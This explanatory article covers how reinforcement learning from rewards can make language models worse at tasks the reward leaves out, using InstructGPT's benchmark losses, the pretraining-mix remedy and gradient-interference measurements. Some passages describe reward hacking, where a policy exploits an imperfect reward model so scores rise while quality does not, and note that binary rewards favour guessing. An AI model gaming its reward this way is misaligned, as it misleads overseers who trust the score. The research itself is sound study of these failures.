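# Why reinforcement learning from a reward can make language models worse at tasks the reward does not cover

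## What does the reward score, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts and making the kinds that score well more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can already write. The score for each of the model's answers, called the reward, comes either from a second network that imitates human judgements or from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code.

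Any reward used to train a language model covers only some prompts and some qualities of an answer, but people use the finished model for much more. Researchers have found that the model sometimes gets worse at things the reward doesn't cover. They only partly understand how large these losses are, what causes them and whether developers can avoid them. Much depends on what the reward left out.

### From raw text to a reward model

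Take the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and follow it through training.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token counts equally, whatever its quality or later use. The trained network continues text. Given the question about leaves, it might explain chlorophyll or produce three more quiz questions, since web pages contain both.

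Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write such examples and to judge the model's own attempts. For example, if a contractor wrote a good short answer about leaves, training would raise the probability of each word in it. OpenAI's resulting InstructGPT models set the pattern for much later work.

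Next come comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These judgements are the preference data. A further network, the reward model, then learns to turn a prompt and an answer into a single score that agrees with them. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

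$$
\text{loss}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the implied probability that a person would prefer it is 73%, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

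This formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer about leaves would change nothing. It also includes only the prompts that contractors saw, so scores for other prompts depend on how the network generalises. Even for the kinds of prompts contractors saw, the score is a rough guide to their preferences. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate, so there may not have been much more to learn from their choices.

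### The objective

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. It defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy generates an answer about leaves, the reward model scores it, and an update to the network's weights makes that kind of answer more or less likely. Training is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the current model, or a version a few updates old, rather than a fixed set of examples. When the score comes from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

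Raising the score alone is risky, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and deduct something from the reward as the policy moves away from it:

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]
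$$

The training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a particular answer, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the deduction for that answer is about 0.07 points.

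This objective has an exact solution, which Wang and colleagues set out:

$$
\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}
$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting more extreme.

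In the objective, $x \sim D$ means that the prompts come from the training set $D$, so both the reward and the KL penalty are computed only on training prompts. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the penalty, as currently used, therefore cannot guarantee that the model keeps its broader knowledge. If a policy answered the training prompts perfectly, writing gibberish in response to every other prompt would not lower its objective. Real networks don't behave like that, but they do share weights across prompts, so an update made for one prompt can change the answers to others.

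### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximise, and an algorithm maximises it in small steps. For years the standard choice was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games.

PPO collects a batch of answers and makes several updates on it. For each token it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the policy now and its probability when the batch was collected. It also needs an advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO then maximises

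$$
\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]
$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that helped can gain credit until it is 20% more likely than before. Past that point the clipped term is flat, so the token gains nothing more from this batch. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so if an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the full unclipped term applies and pushes it back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

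PPO's clipping is a weak safeguard against forgetting. The ratio it clips compares the policy with a recent version of itself, and that version is replaced with each batch. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds, it ends up about six times as high. Only the KL penalty compares the policy with the model from before reinforcement learning, and clipping and the penalty both use only answers to training prompts.

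To estimate advantages, PPO for language models usually trains yet another network, the value model, about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with something simpler: group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

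$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a maths problem. Four are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL term is in the loss instead of the reward. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and only the KL term contributes to the update from that prompt.

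### A checker in place of the reward model

Some answers can be scored without a model of human preferences, such as the answer to a sum or a program that must pass tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named training on such answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The loop and the KL penalty are the same as before. The only change is that a fixed function replaces the reward model, giving 10 points if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions with constraints that a program can check.

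*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the idea much further by training a pretrained model, with no SFT, on mathematics, coding and logic problems and rewarding correct answers in the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided reward models for these problems because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. Many developers now use both rules and reward models. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, for example, used rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones.

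The KL penalty has tended to weaken in later work. DeepSeek-R1's training used a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The policy can therefore move far from the original model, because the penalty measures drift only from the latest reference. According to Phan and colleagues, recent training recipes for reasoning often reduce or drop the penalty to encourage exploration.

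### Three gaps

A reward can fail to cover what people later care about in three ways, and they put different pressures on the policy.

**Missing prompts.** If a company trains its model with rewards only on maths problems, no wedding toast ever receives a score. Any change in how well the model writes toasts is a side effect of updates made for other prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on checkable problems, looks like an example. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering (questions on any subject) to this narrow focus. But the model had skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it may never have written good answers, and its weakness is a loss only if the earlier model did better.

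Preference data have similar gaps. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data were in English, and only 2.6% of the API prompts used for the reward model were questions about a supplied text. Sparse data on a task doesn't necessarily make the model worse at it, though. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes followed instructions in other languages, despite being trained on very few.

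Reward scores can be unreliable even for prompts that appear in training, if the reward model wasn't trained to judge answers to that kind of prompt. For example, a reward model might be trained on comparisons of recipes, emails and travel tips, then used to score answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. A warm, neatly laid out answer may score well whether or not it is true, and the policy learns from that score just as it would from an accurate one.

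The errors can also be systematic. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic, which collected separate preference data for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A preference model trained on only one of them did worse than chance at predicting people's choices on the other, so a policy trained on such scores would move in the wrong direction. A model trained on both sets handled both well. The reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, none of them to reasoning questions. That isn't a problem as long as a rule-based checker scores the reasoning prompts instead.

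This gap can also open during training, even if the prompts stay the same. As the policy improves, it writes answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and describes experiments that retrain the reward model on new answers during training.

The rule in *Tulu 3* gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no good idea what year a small local bridge opened, a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right still earns half a point on average. The reward therefore favours guessing on such questions, although nobody chose that as a goal.

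A reward based only on the final answer also leaves out calibration. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, but "certainly 42" and "perhaps 42" earn the same points. Rewards can leave out readability too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, and its reward did not penalize this. For the later model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

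For diagnosis, it matters whether the reward fails to score a quality or the training set lacks a type of prompt. Training directly changes the model's answers to the prompts it includes, so unscored qualities of those answers, such as calibration or readability, will drift in whatever direction makes correct answers more likely. Training affects answers to missing prompts only indirectly.

### "Alignment tax" and three kinds of harm

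"Alignment tax" is the usual name for what a model loses when developers train it to follow human preferences. Before there were experiments on this loss, Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk published that April, used the phrase for the cost of insisting on AI systems aligned with human values. The EA Forum still defines it that broadly, as any additional cost of making AI aligned. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave it the narrower sense now in common use, a loss of performance measurable by testing a model with and without the alignment intervention.

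Askell and colleagues put a long prompt of fourteen example conversations before the user's request, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Neither method was reinforcement learning. With the prompt, small models got noticeably worse at writing Python, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better. Askell and colleagues added that more intensive methods might still make models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF and did find losses in performance.

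A lower score after training can have several causes, and people often run three of them together.

Forgetting is a fall in performance on a task that the model could do before training. To detect it, researchers test the model on a task that the reward doesn't score, both before and after training. If performance falls, the model may still have the ability but no longer use it by default.

Narrowing means that a model concentrates on fewer kinds of answer to the same prompt, and it can happen on the rewarded task itself. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is 97%. If it always solves one and never solves the other after training, its pass@1 rises to 50% and its pass@10 falls to 50%. Phan and colleagues list this pattern among the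 recurring failures of RLVR, separately from the loss of general abilities.

In reward exploitation, also known as reward hacking or over-optimisation, the policy learns to give answers that the reward overrates, so the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this with a test that Wang and colleagues also describe. They split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against one and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed at first, but at high reward they diverged, with the reward model used in training overrating the policy's answers. This can happen without the policy forgetting anything, and a developer who saw only the training reward would have seen steady progress.

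## What did InstructGPT lose when it was trained on human preferences?

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human preferences and compared its scores on standard tests of reading, translation and reasoning with the original model's. Most later discussion of the alignment tax goes back to those scores. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so we can't use the size of its losses to estimate those of current models, but how the losses arose and what reduced them are still relevant.

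OpenAI had a practical reason to look for such losses. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT as the default model on the company's paid service, argued that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment method if it makes models worse at tasks people care about. The scores below are for the research models, which were trained by a slightly different method from the models on that service.

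### What the training data covered

The team trained GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model about 33,000 and PPO about 31,000. The PPO prompts all came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website, so they reflect what those customers wanted from the model.

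Most of the reward model's customer prompts asked for new writing. Requests to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, and brainstorming made up another 11.2%. Few prompts involved a supplied text; 2.6% asked questions about one, and 1.9% asked the model to extract information. Translation had no category of its own, but it appears in the sample prompts published by Ouyang and colleagues under rewriting, which made up 6.6%. Almost all the data was in English, so French can have had only a tiny share.

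Reading-comprehension questions were rare in the preference data, but the model used to initialize the reward model had already been trained on some. This was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, two of which, DROP and QuAC, were also used as tests. The team chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons and got similar results from others.

### The scores

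Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to customers' prompts over those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But InstructGPT got worse on public benchmarks, most clearly on three of them.

In SQuADv2, the model gets a passage and a question, and has to answer from the passage or write "Not in background" if the answer isn't there. DROP requires a small calculation or comparison. For example, one passage lists a city's population by age group, and the model has to say which group had the second most people. The third test is translation from French into English.

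The table shows results for the largest models. Prompts in the few-shot rows included worked examples, while those in the zero-shot row had only an instruction and the question. PPO-ptx is a version of PPO that mixes ordinary pretraining text into the training, and the team named this version InstructGPT.

| Test (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
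| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, few-shot (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the expected answer. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference translation. A perfect match scores 100 on both.

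With plain PPO, the model lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, 7.5 on DROP and 13.4 on translation. These losses were large enough that the smallest GPT-3, with less than a hundredth as many parameters, beat the largest PPO model on SQuADv2 and translation, scoring 58.9 and 31.4.

Some scores rose or stayed the same. On RTE, a test of whether a statement follows from a short passage, the PPO model's few-shot score rose by almost ten points. That is only about 27 more correct answers, since the test has 277 questions, but the zero-shot score also rose, from 56.3% to 70.4%. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the few-shot score stayed at 94.4%.

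On all three tests with clear losses, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, lost the most points and the 6-billion-parameter model lost the fewest. On few-shot SQuADv2, for example, the smallest model lost 10.8 points, the 6-billion-parameter model 10.0 and the largest 17.8. By contrast, Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic found RLHF made its small models worse on standard benchmarks and its large models better.

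### Lost ability or a different style of answer?

A model can answer correctly and still get a lower F1 score. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "25 to 44 years old", the response contains the full expected answer, but only three of its five words match, so its F1 score is 75 instead of 100. Training on human preferences could well teach a model to write fuller answers, because people often like them.

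*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much answer format can affect the scores of OpenAI's later models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had tuned for chat, scored 55.7 on SQuADv2 with no worked examples and 80.0 with three. Without examples, it tended to write whole sentences, which often contained the right answer. The examples showed it that a word or phrase was enough. Similarly, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO, scored slightly below its supervised predecessor, text-davinci-002, with no examples, but four points above it with three.

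Style probably explains less of InstructGPT's losses, because they remained when the prompt contained examples. On SQuADv2, the PPO model scored 20.6 points below GPT-3 without examples and 17.8 points below it with them. PPO also lowered the score by about three points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. Wordiness can't lower that score, because the model doesn't write anything and the researchers only compare the probabilities it gives to four possible continuations.

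But that is much less than the loss on SQuADv2, and the two tests measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much of the SQuADv2 loss was due to style. The scoring also cut off every written answer at the first line break, so a model that opened with an introductory line and put its answer on the next would have got almost no credit. Someone would have had to read the answers and mark them for correctness to separate ability from style, but Ouyang and colleagues report only automatic scores for these tests.

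### Which stage of training caused the loss?

On zero-shot DROP, the PPO model scored 14.5 points below GPT-3, but the SFT model, which was fine-tuned to imitate the contractors' examples, was already 11.7 points below. Imitation seems to have caused most of that loss, and reinforcement learning a little more. On few-shot SQuADv2, reinforcement learning seems to have caused most of the loss, since the score fell 3.9 points after SFT and another 14.0 after PPO.

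Neither subtraction reliably measures the effect of PPO, because PPO didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model had gone through the contractors' examples 16 times, while PPO's starting model had gone through them twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The published benchmark scores don't include this starting model.

Subtracting the SFT model's score from the PPO model's can misstate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from a different model. That model had much less supervised training, and some pretraining text was included to stabilize it. On few-shot SQuADv2, a test of reading comprehension, the smallest SFT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 46.6 and the PPO model of the same size scored 48.1. PPO's actual starting point may have scored well above 46.6, so PPO may have lowered the score even though the subtraction gives a gain of 1.5 points.

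Two comparisons in the table are sounder. Comparing GPT-3 with PPO shows the effect of the whole procedure, including supervised training. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx shows the effect of adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning, since both runs began from the same kind of model and used the same reward model.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) fixed the problem with the baseline by comparing the model after RLHF with the exact model from which RLHF had started. It reused several of these tests on a smaller open model. *RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and reinforcement learning directly, and both found less forgetting with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's scores can't settle which method causes less forgetting.

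### Mixing pretraining text back in

The team's remedy was to keep training the model on the kind of text it had learned from originally. PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual objective:

$$
J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]
$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before, and $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the data used to train GPT-3. The new term is the log probability that the policy assigns to text from that data, and the coefficient $\gamma$ sets its weight. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO.

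Suppose an update for a customer's prompt also lowers the policy's probability for the actual next word in a web page about French cooking from 50% to 25%. The log probability of that word drops by 0.69, and the new pretraining term pushes it back up. This correction doesn't require a reward model score or a customer prompt about French cooking, so broad pretraining text gives the model a training signal on subjects that the preference data hardly touched.

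At each step, the team computed one gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) from the reward and another from pretraining text, multiplied the second by 27.8, and added it to the first. PPO ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, and the model saw each prompt about eight times. The team used eight pretraining examples per episode, about two million in all.

Using eight pretraining examples per episode doubled the training time, but it was a compromise. With only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. In early experiments with 32, contractors rated the answers more highly, but training took several times as long. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model took far less computation than training GPT-3, at 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640.

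The largest PPO-ptx model recovered all of the few-shot performance that plain PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation. The model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and the contractors liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO. The SQuADv2 result needs some caution because the team used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose $\gamma$. Translation may be the fairer test, and there the model still scored 3.2 points below GPT-3.

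PPO-ptx regained only about two of the 14.5 points lost on zero-shot DROP. Training on pretraining text evidently restored much of the model's ability to pick up a task from examples, but little of its score when it had only an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the style of the model's answers changed, which worked examples would correct but an instruction alone would not.

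Mixing pretraining text into the training can also bring back behaviour that developers wanted to remove. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader judged 31% of the smallest GPT-3's answers true, compared with 55% after plain PPO and 30% after PPO-ptx. The automatic grader overstated the gains from PPO, according to a note in the paper's acknowledgements, but human graders also found the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3. Most of the gain remained at 175 billion parameters, with 71% true answers for PPO-ptx and 76% for PPO. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing in pretraining data may make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contains it, and suggest filtering out toxic text.

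### What the team tried instead

The team tested the remedy by changing one setting at a time, mostly on the smallest model.

The team first varied $\gamma$. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered at values of 20 or more. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, because the policy was trained on two goals at once, but contractors' ratings hardly depended on the exact value. They chose 27.8, which worked well at all three model sizes.

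A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler fix, since PPO already had one. The team removed the pretraining term and gradually raised the penalty's coefficient from its default of 0.02, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover even at 2.0, a hundred times the default, since the penalty covers only the training prompts. The reward also fell sharply. The penalty still served its original purpose of keeping the policy from exploiting the reward model. In runs with pretraining text, contractors gave the best ratings to models trained with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings to those trained with 0 or 2.

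*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a partly different result. The Qwen team used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and an added pretraining term. They found the KL penalty strong enough to counter the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code and mathematics. This conflicts with OpenAI's result on SQuADv2 and DROP, which are reading-comprehension tests. The two results are hard to reconcile because the Qwen team tied its finding to its particular reward model and published no scores to support it. For instance, a reward model that pulls the policy less far from its starting point would need a smaller penalty.

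The two teams largely agree on the pretraining term. The Qwen team also needed far more pretraining data than PPO data. Setting the term's coefficient too high made the model learn less from the reward, and setting it too low barely reduced the alignment tax.

In the last experiment, the OpenAI team doubled the training run to 512,000 episodes, still mixing in pretraining text, and repeated it with three random seeds. Early in training, the model did better than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP, but its scores then fell and ended slightly below GPT-3's. So even with pretraining text mixed in, the measured loss depended on when the team stopped training. The team did not find it helpful to train beyond 256,000 episodes.

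### French stories and questions about code

The same paper also gives examples where the training helped with tasks the preference data hardly covered. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing exercises in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When the researchers asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

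Very few of the training prompts were in French or about code, so the model seems to have learned something general about following instructions. But what it learned didn't always transfer fully. When asked in Swedish for a similar story about a frog, InstructGPT wrote one, but mostly in English.

This evidence is much weaker than the benchmark scores. The researchers chose prompts that illustrated the behaviour, although they didn't select among the answers, and they didn't measure how often the behaviour occurred. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, and in the code example it answered the question about half the time. The InstructGPT answers came from the PPO-ptx model, which was still training on general web text, and the paper has no matching examples from plain PPO. The pretraining text may have helped preserve the model's French while the reward trained it to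 follow instructions.

Training made the model worse at one task involving French and better at another. After PPO, the largest model was 13 points worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English. The PPO-ptx model was still slightly worse, but it could follow the French instruction to write a story about a frog, which GPT-3 had merely continued. GPT-3 already translated well from worked examples, so training could easily disturb that ability. It could also already write French, but it lacked the habit of treating the prompt as a request, which the contractors had rewarded in thousands of English prompts.

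## How can training on some prompts change the answers to others?

After training on human preferences, InstructGPT was worse at translating French and better at following instructions in French, though very few of its training prompts were in French. Both changes were possible because the model uses largely the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes one answer more likely also shifts the probabilities of answers to other prompts.

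### The effect of a single update

Suppose the policy writes answer $y$ to a training prompt $x$, and the answer gets the advantage $A(x,y)$. If the advantage is positive, the update moves the weights a small step in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. If it is negative, the step goes the other way. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write out what this does to any other answer $y'$ to any other prompt $x'$:

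$$
\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x') \big\rangle
$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which that answer's log probability changes as the weight increases. The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the weight changes that make each answer more likely are mostly in the same direction, and negative if they are mostly in opposite directions. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it ignores effects proportional to $\eta^2$ and smaller.

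Suppose $x$ is a maths problem, $y$ is a correct solution with the final number in a box, and $x'$ is a request for a wedding toast. Rewarding the solution makes a good toast less likely if the inner product with that toast is negative, and makes a toast that ends in a boxed number more likely if the inner product with that toast is positive. Either change makes the model worse at writing toasts.

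Damage of this kind tends to correct itself on a rewarded prompt. The policy soon generates new answers to the prompt, the bad ones get low rewards, and the next updates make them less likely. But maths training doesn't sample toasts, so the reward supplies no gradient to repair them. They recover only if an update made for another prompt happens to help.

### Two prompts and two weights

A toy policy with two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, shows the whole process. Each prompt is a pair of numbers $x$, and the policy answers it correctly with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in the reward model's loss. Prompt A is $(1, -1)$, and the policy earns a reward for answering it correctly. Prompt B is $(0, 1)$ and never appears in training.

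Training starts at $w = (0, 1)$, where $w \cdot A = -1$ gives 27% success on A and $w \cdot B = 1$ gives 73% success on B.

The gradient of the log probability of success on A is $(1-p)A$, where $p$ is the current success rate, so rewarding a correct answer moves $w$ in the direction $(1, -1)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, the first correct answer moves $w$ to about $(0.07, 0.93)$. Success on A rises from 26.9% to 29.9%, and success on B falls from 73.1% to 71.6%. The gradients are $(0.731, -0.731)$ for A and $(0, 0.269)$ for B, and their inner product is −0.197. The formula therefore predicts that the log probability of success on B will drop by 0.0197, which is close to the actual drop of 0.0202.

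Every later update, including those that penalize wrong answers, points in the same direction, so $w$ can only move along the line $(t, 1-t)$. At $t = 2$, where $w = (2, -1)$, the policy succeeds on A 95% of the time and on B only 27%.

The policy could have learned A just as well without getting worse at B. At $w = (4, 1)$, $w \cdot A$ is also 3 and $w \cdot B$ is still 1.

| Weights | Success on A | Success on B | KL divergence on A | KL divergence on B |
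|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the start | 27% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 95% | 27% | 1.07 | 0.46 |
| (4, 1) | 95% | 73% | 1.07 | 0 |

Training on A alone cannot reach $(4, 1)$, which lies off the line. That point is also 4 away from the start, while the harmful solution is only 2.8 away, so preferring smaller changes to the weights would still lead to the harmful solution here.

### Why clipping and the KL penalty don't protect B

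The usual KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the training prompts, here A. The divergence on A is 1.07 at both solutions, so the penalty cannot favour one over the other. Its gradient also lies along the line, so it can stop the policy earlier but cannot turn it towards $(4, 1)$. If a strong penalty stopped training at 50% success on A, success on B would still have fallen to 62%.

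PPO's clipping has the same limitation. It depends only on the tokens in sampled answers, and all of those answers are to A. In the toy example, clipping could only change how far $w$ moves along the line in each round.

Training on a few examples of B would change this. If the reward also covered B, $(4, 1)$ would score higher than $(2, -1)$, and updates for B would move $w$ in the direction $(0, 1)$. Moving four units along A and four along B leads from the start to exactly $(4, 1)$. This may be why pretraining text restored scores that InstructGPT's KL penalty could not fully restore, even at a hundred times its default strength.

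The toy model is consistent with the finding in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, because the divergence on A and the damage to B grow together as the policy moves along the line. The KL penalty is still a poor safeguard, since another solution with the same divergence would do no damage to B.

The example shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is, because A and B conflict by design. If B were $(1, 0)$, the same training would raise success on it from 50% to 88%. A real model has billions of weights, so it can have far more solutions that suit both tasks, and its gradients change direction as it learns. Training software also usually rescales the update for each weight, so the weights don't move exactly along the gradient.

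### Measurements in language models

Individual test questions provide some of the clearest evidence that the sign of gradient similarity matters. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models and compared the gradient for each test question with the gradient from training. Among questions with negative similarity, the models mostly forgot those with the most negative values. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 137 questions in the most negative third and 4 in the least negative third.

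Reinforcement learning on one maths problem can make a model much worse even at other maths problems. In an experiment in *ReSI-Math* (2026), further RLVR on a single problem raised a model's success on it from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16. But on a family of problems the model had already mastered, its success fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23.

Calculating inner products for every pair of answers would take a lot of computing power, so Nguyen and colleagues measured their effect instead. They had Qwen and Llama models write solutions before RLVR, then tracked the log probability of the correct ones during training. It fell, and the effect of each update on answers outside its batch grew. They conclude that clipping and KL regularisation fail to prevent this. But a lower probability for an old solution doesn't always mean the model has become worse at the problem, because it may now solve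 it another way.

Other teams have compared gradients averaged over whole tasks. They usually report the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The results depend heavily on the tasks:

- Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ten algorithmic puzzles, one after another. The mean cosine between tasks was 0.345, and 82% of pairs were positive. Between the puzzles and a set of algebra tasks, it was about zero.
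- Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained a Llama model on maths and general chat together, and the two gradients frequently conflicted.
- Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found a cosine close to zero between maths and question answering throughout joint training.

The positive cosines are consistent with how little the puzzle model forgot. Training on later puzzles even raised its scores on earlier ones, by 1.6 points on average. But a model can still forget when the cosines are positive. Luo and colleagues also trained a vision-language model on visual puzzles and found positive cosines between all the tasks they compared. In runs of the same kind, later training lowered scores on earlier quantitative puzzles by 18 points on average.

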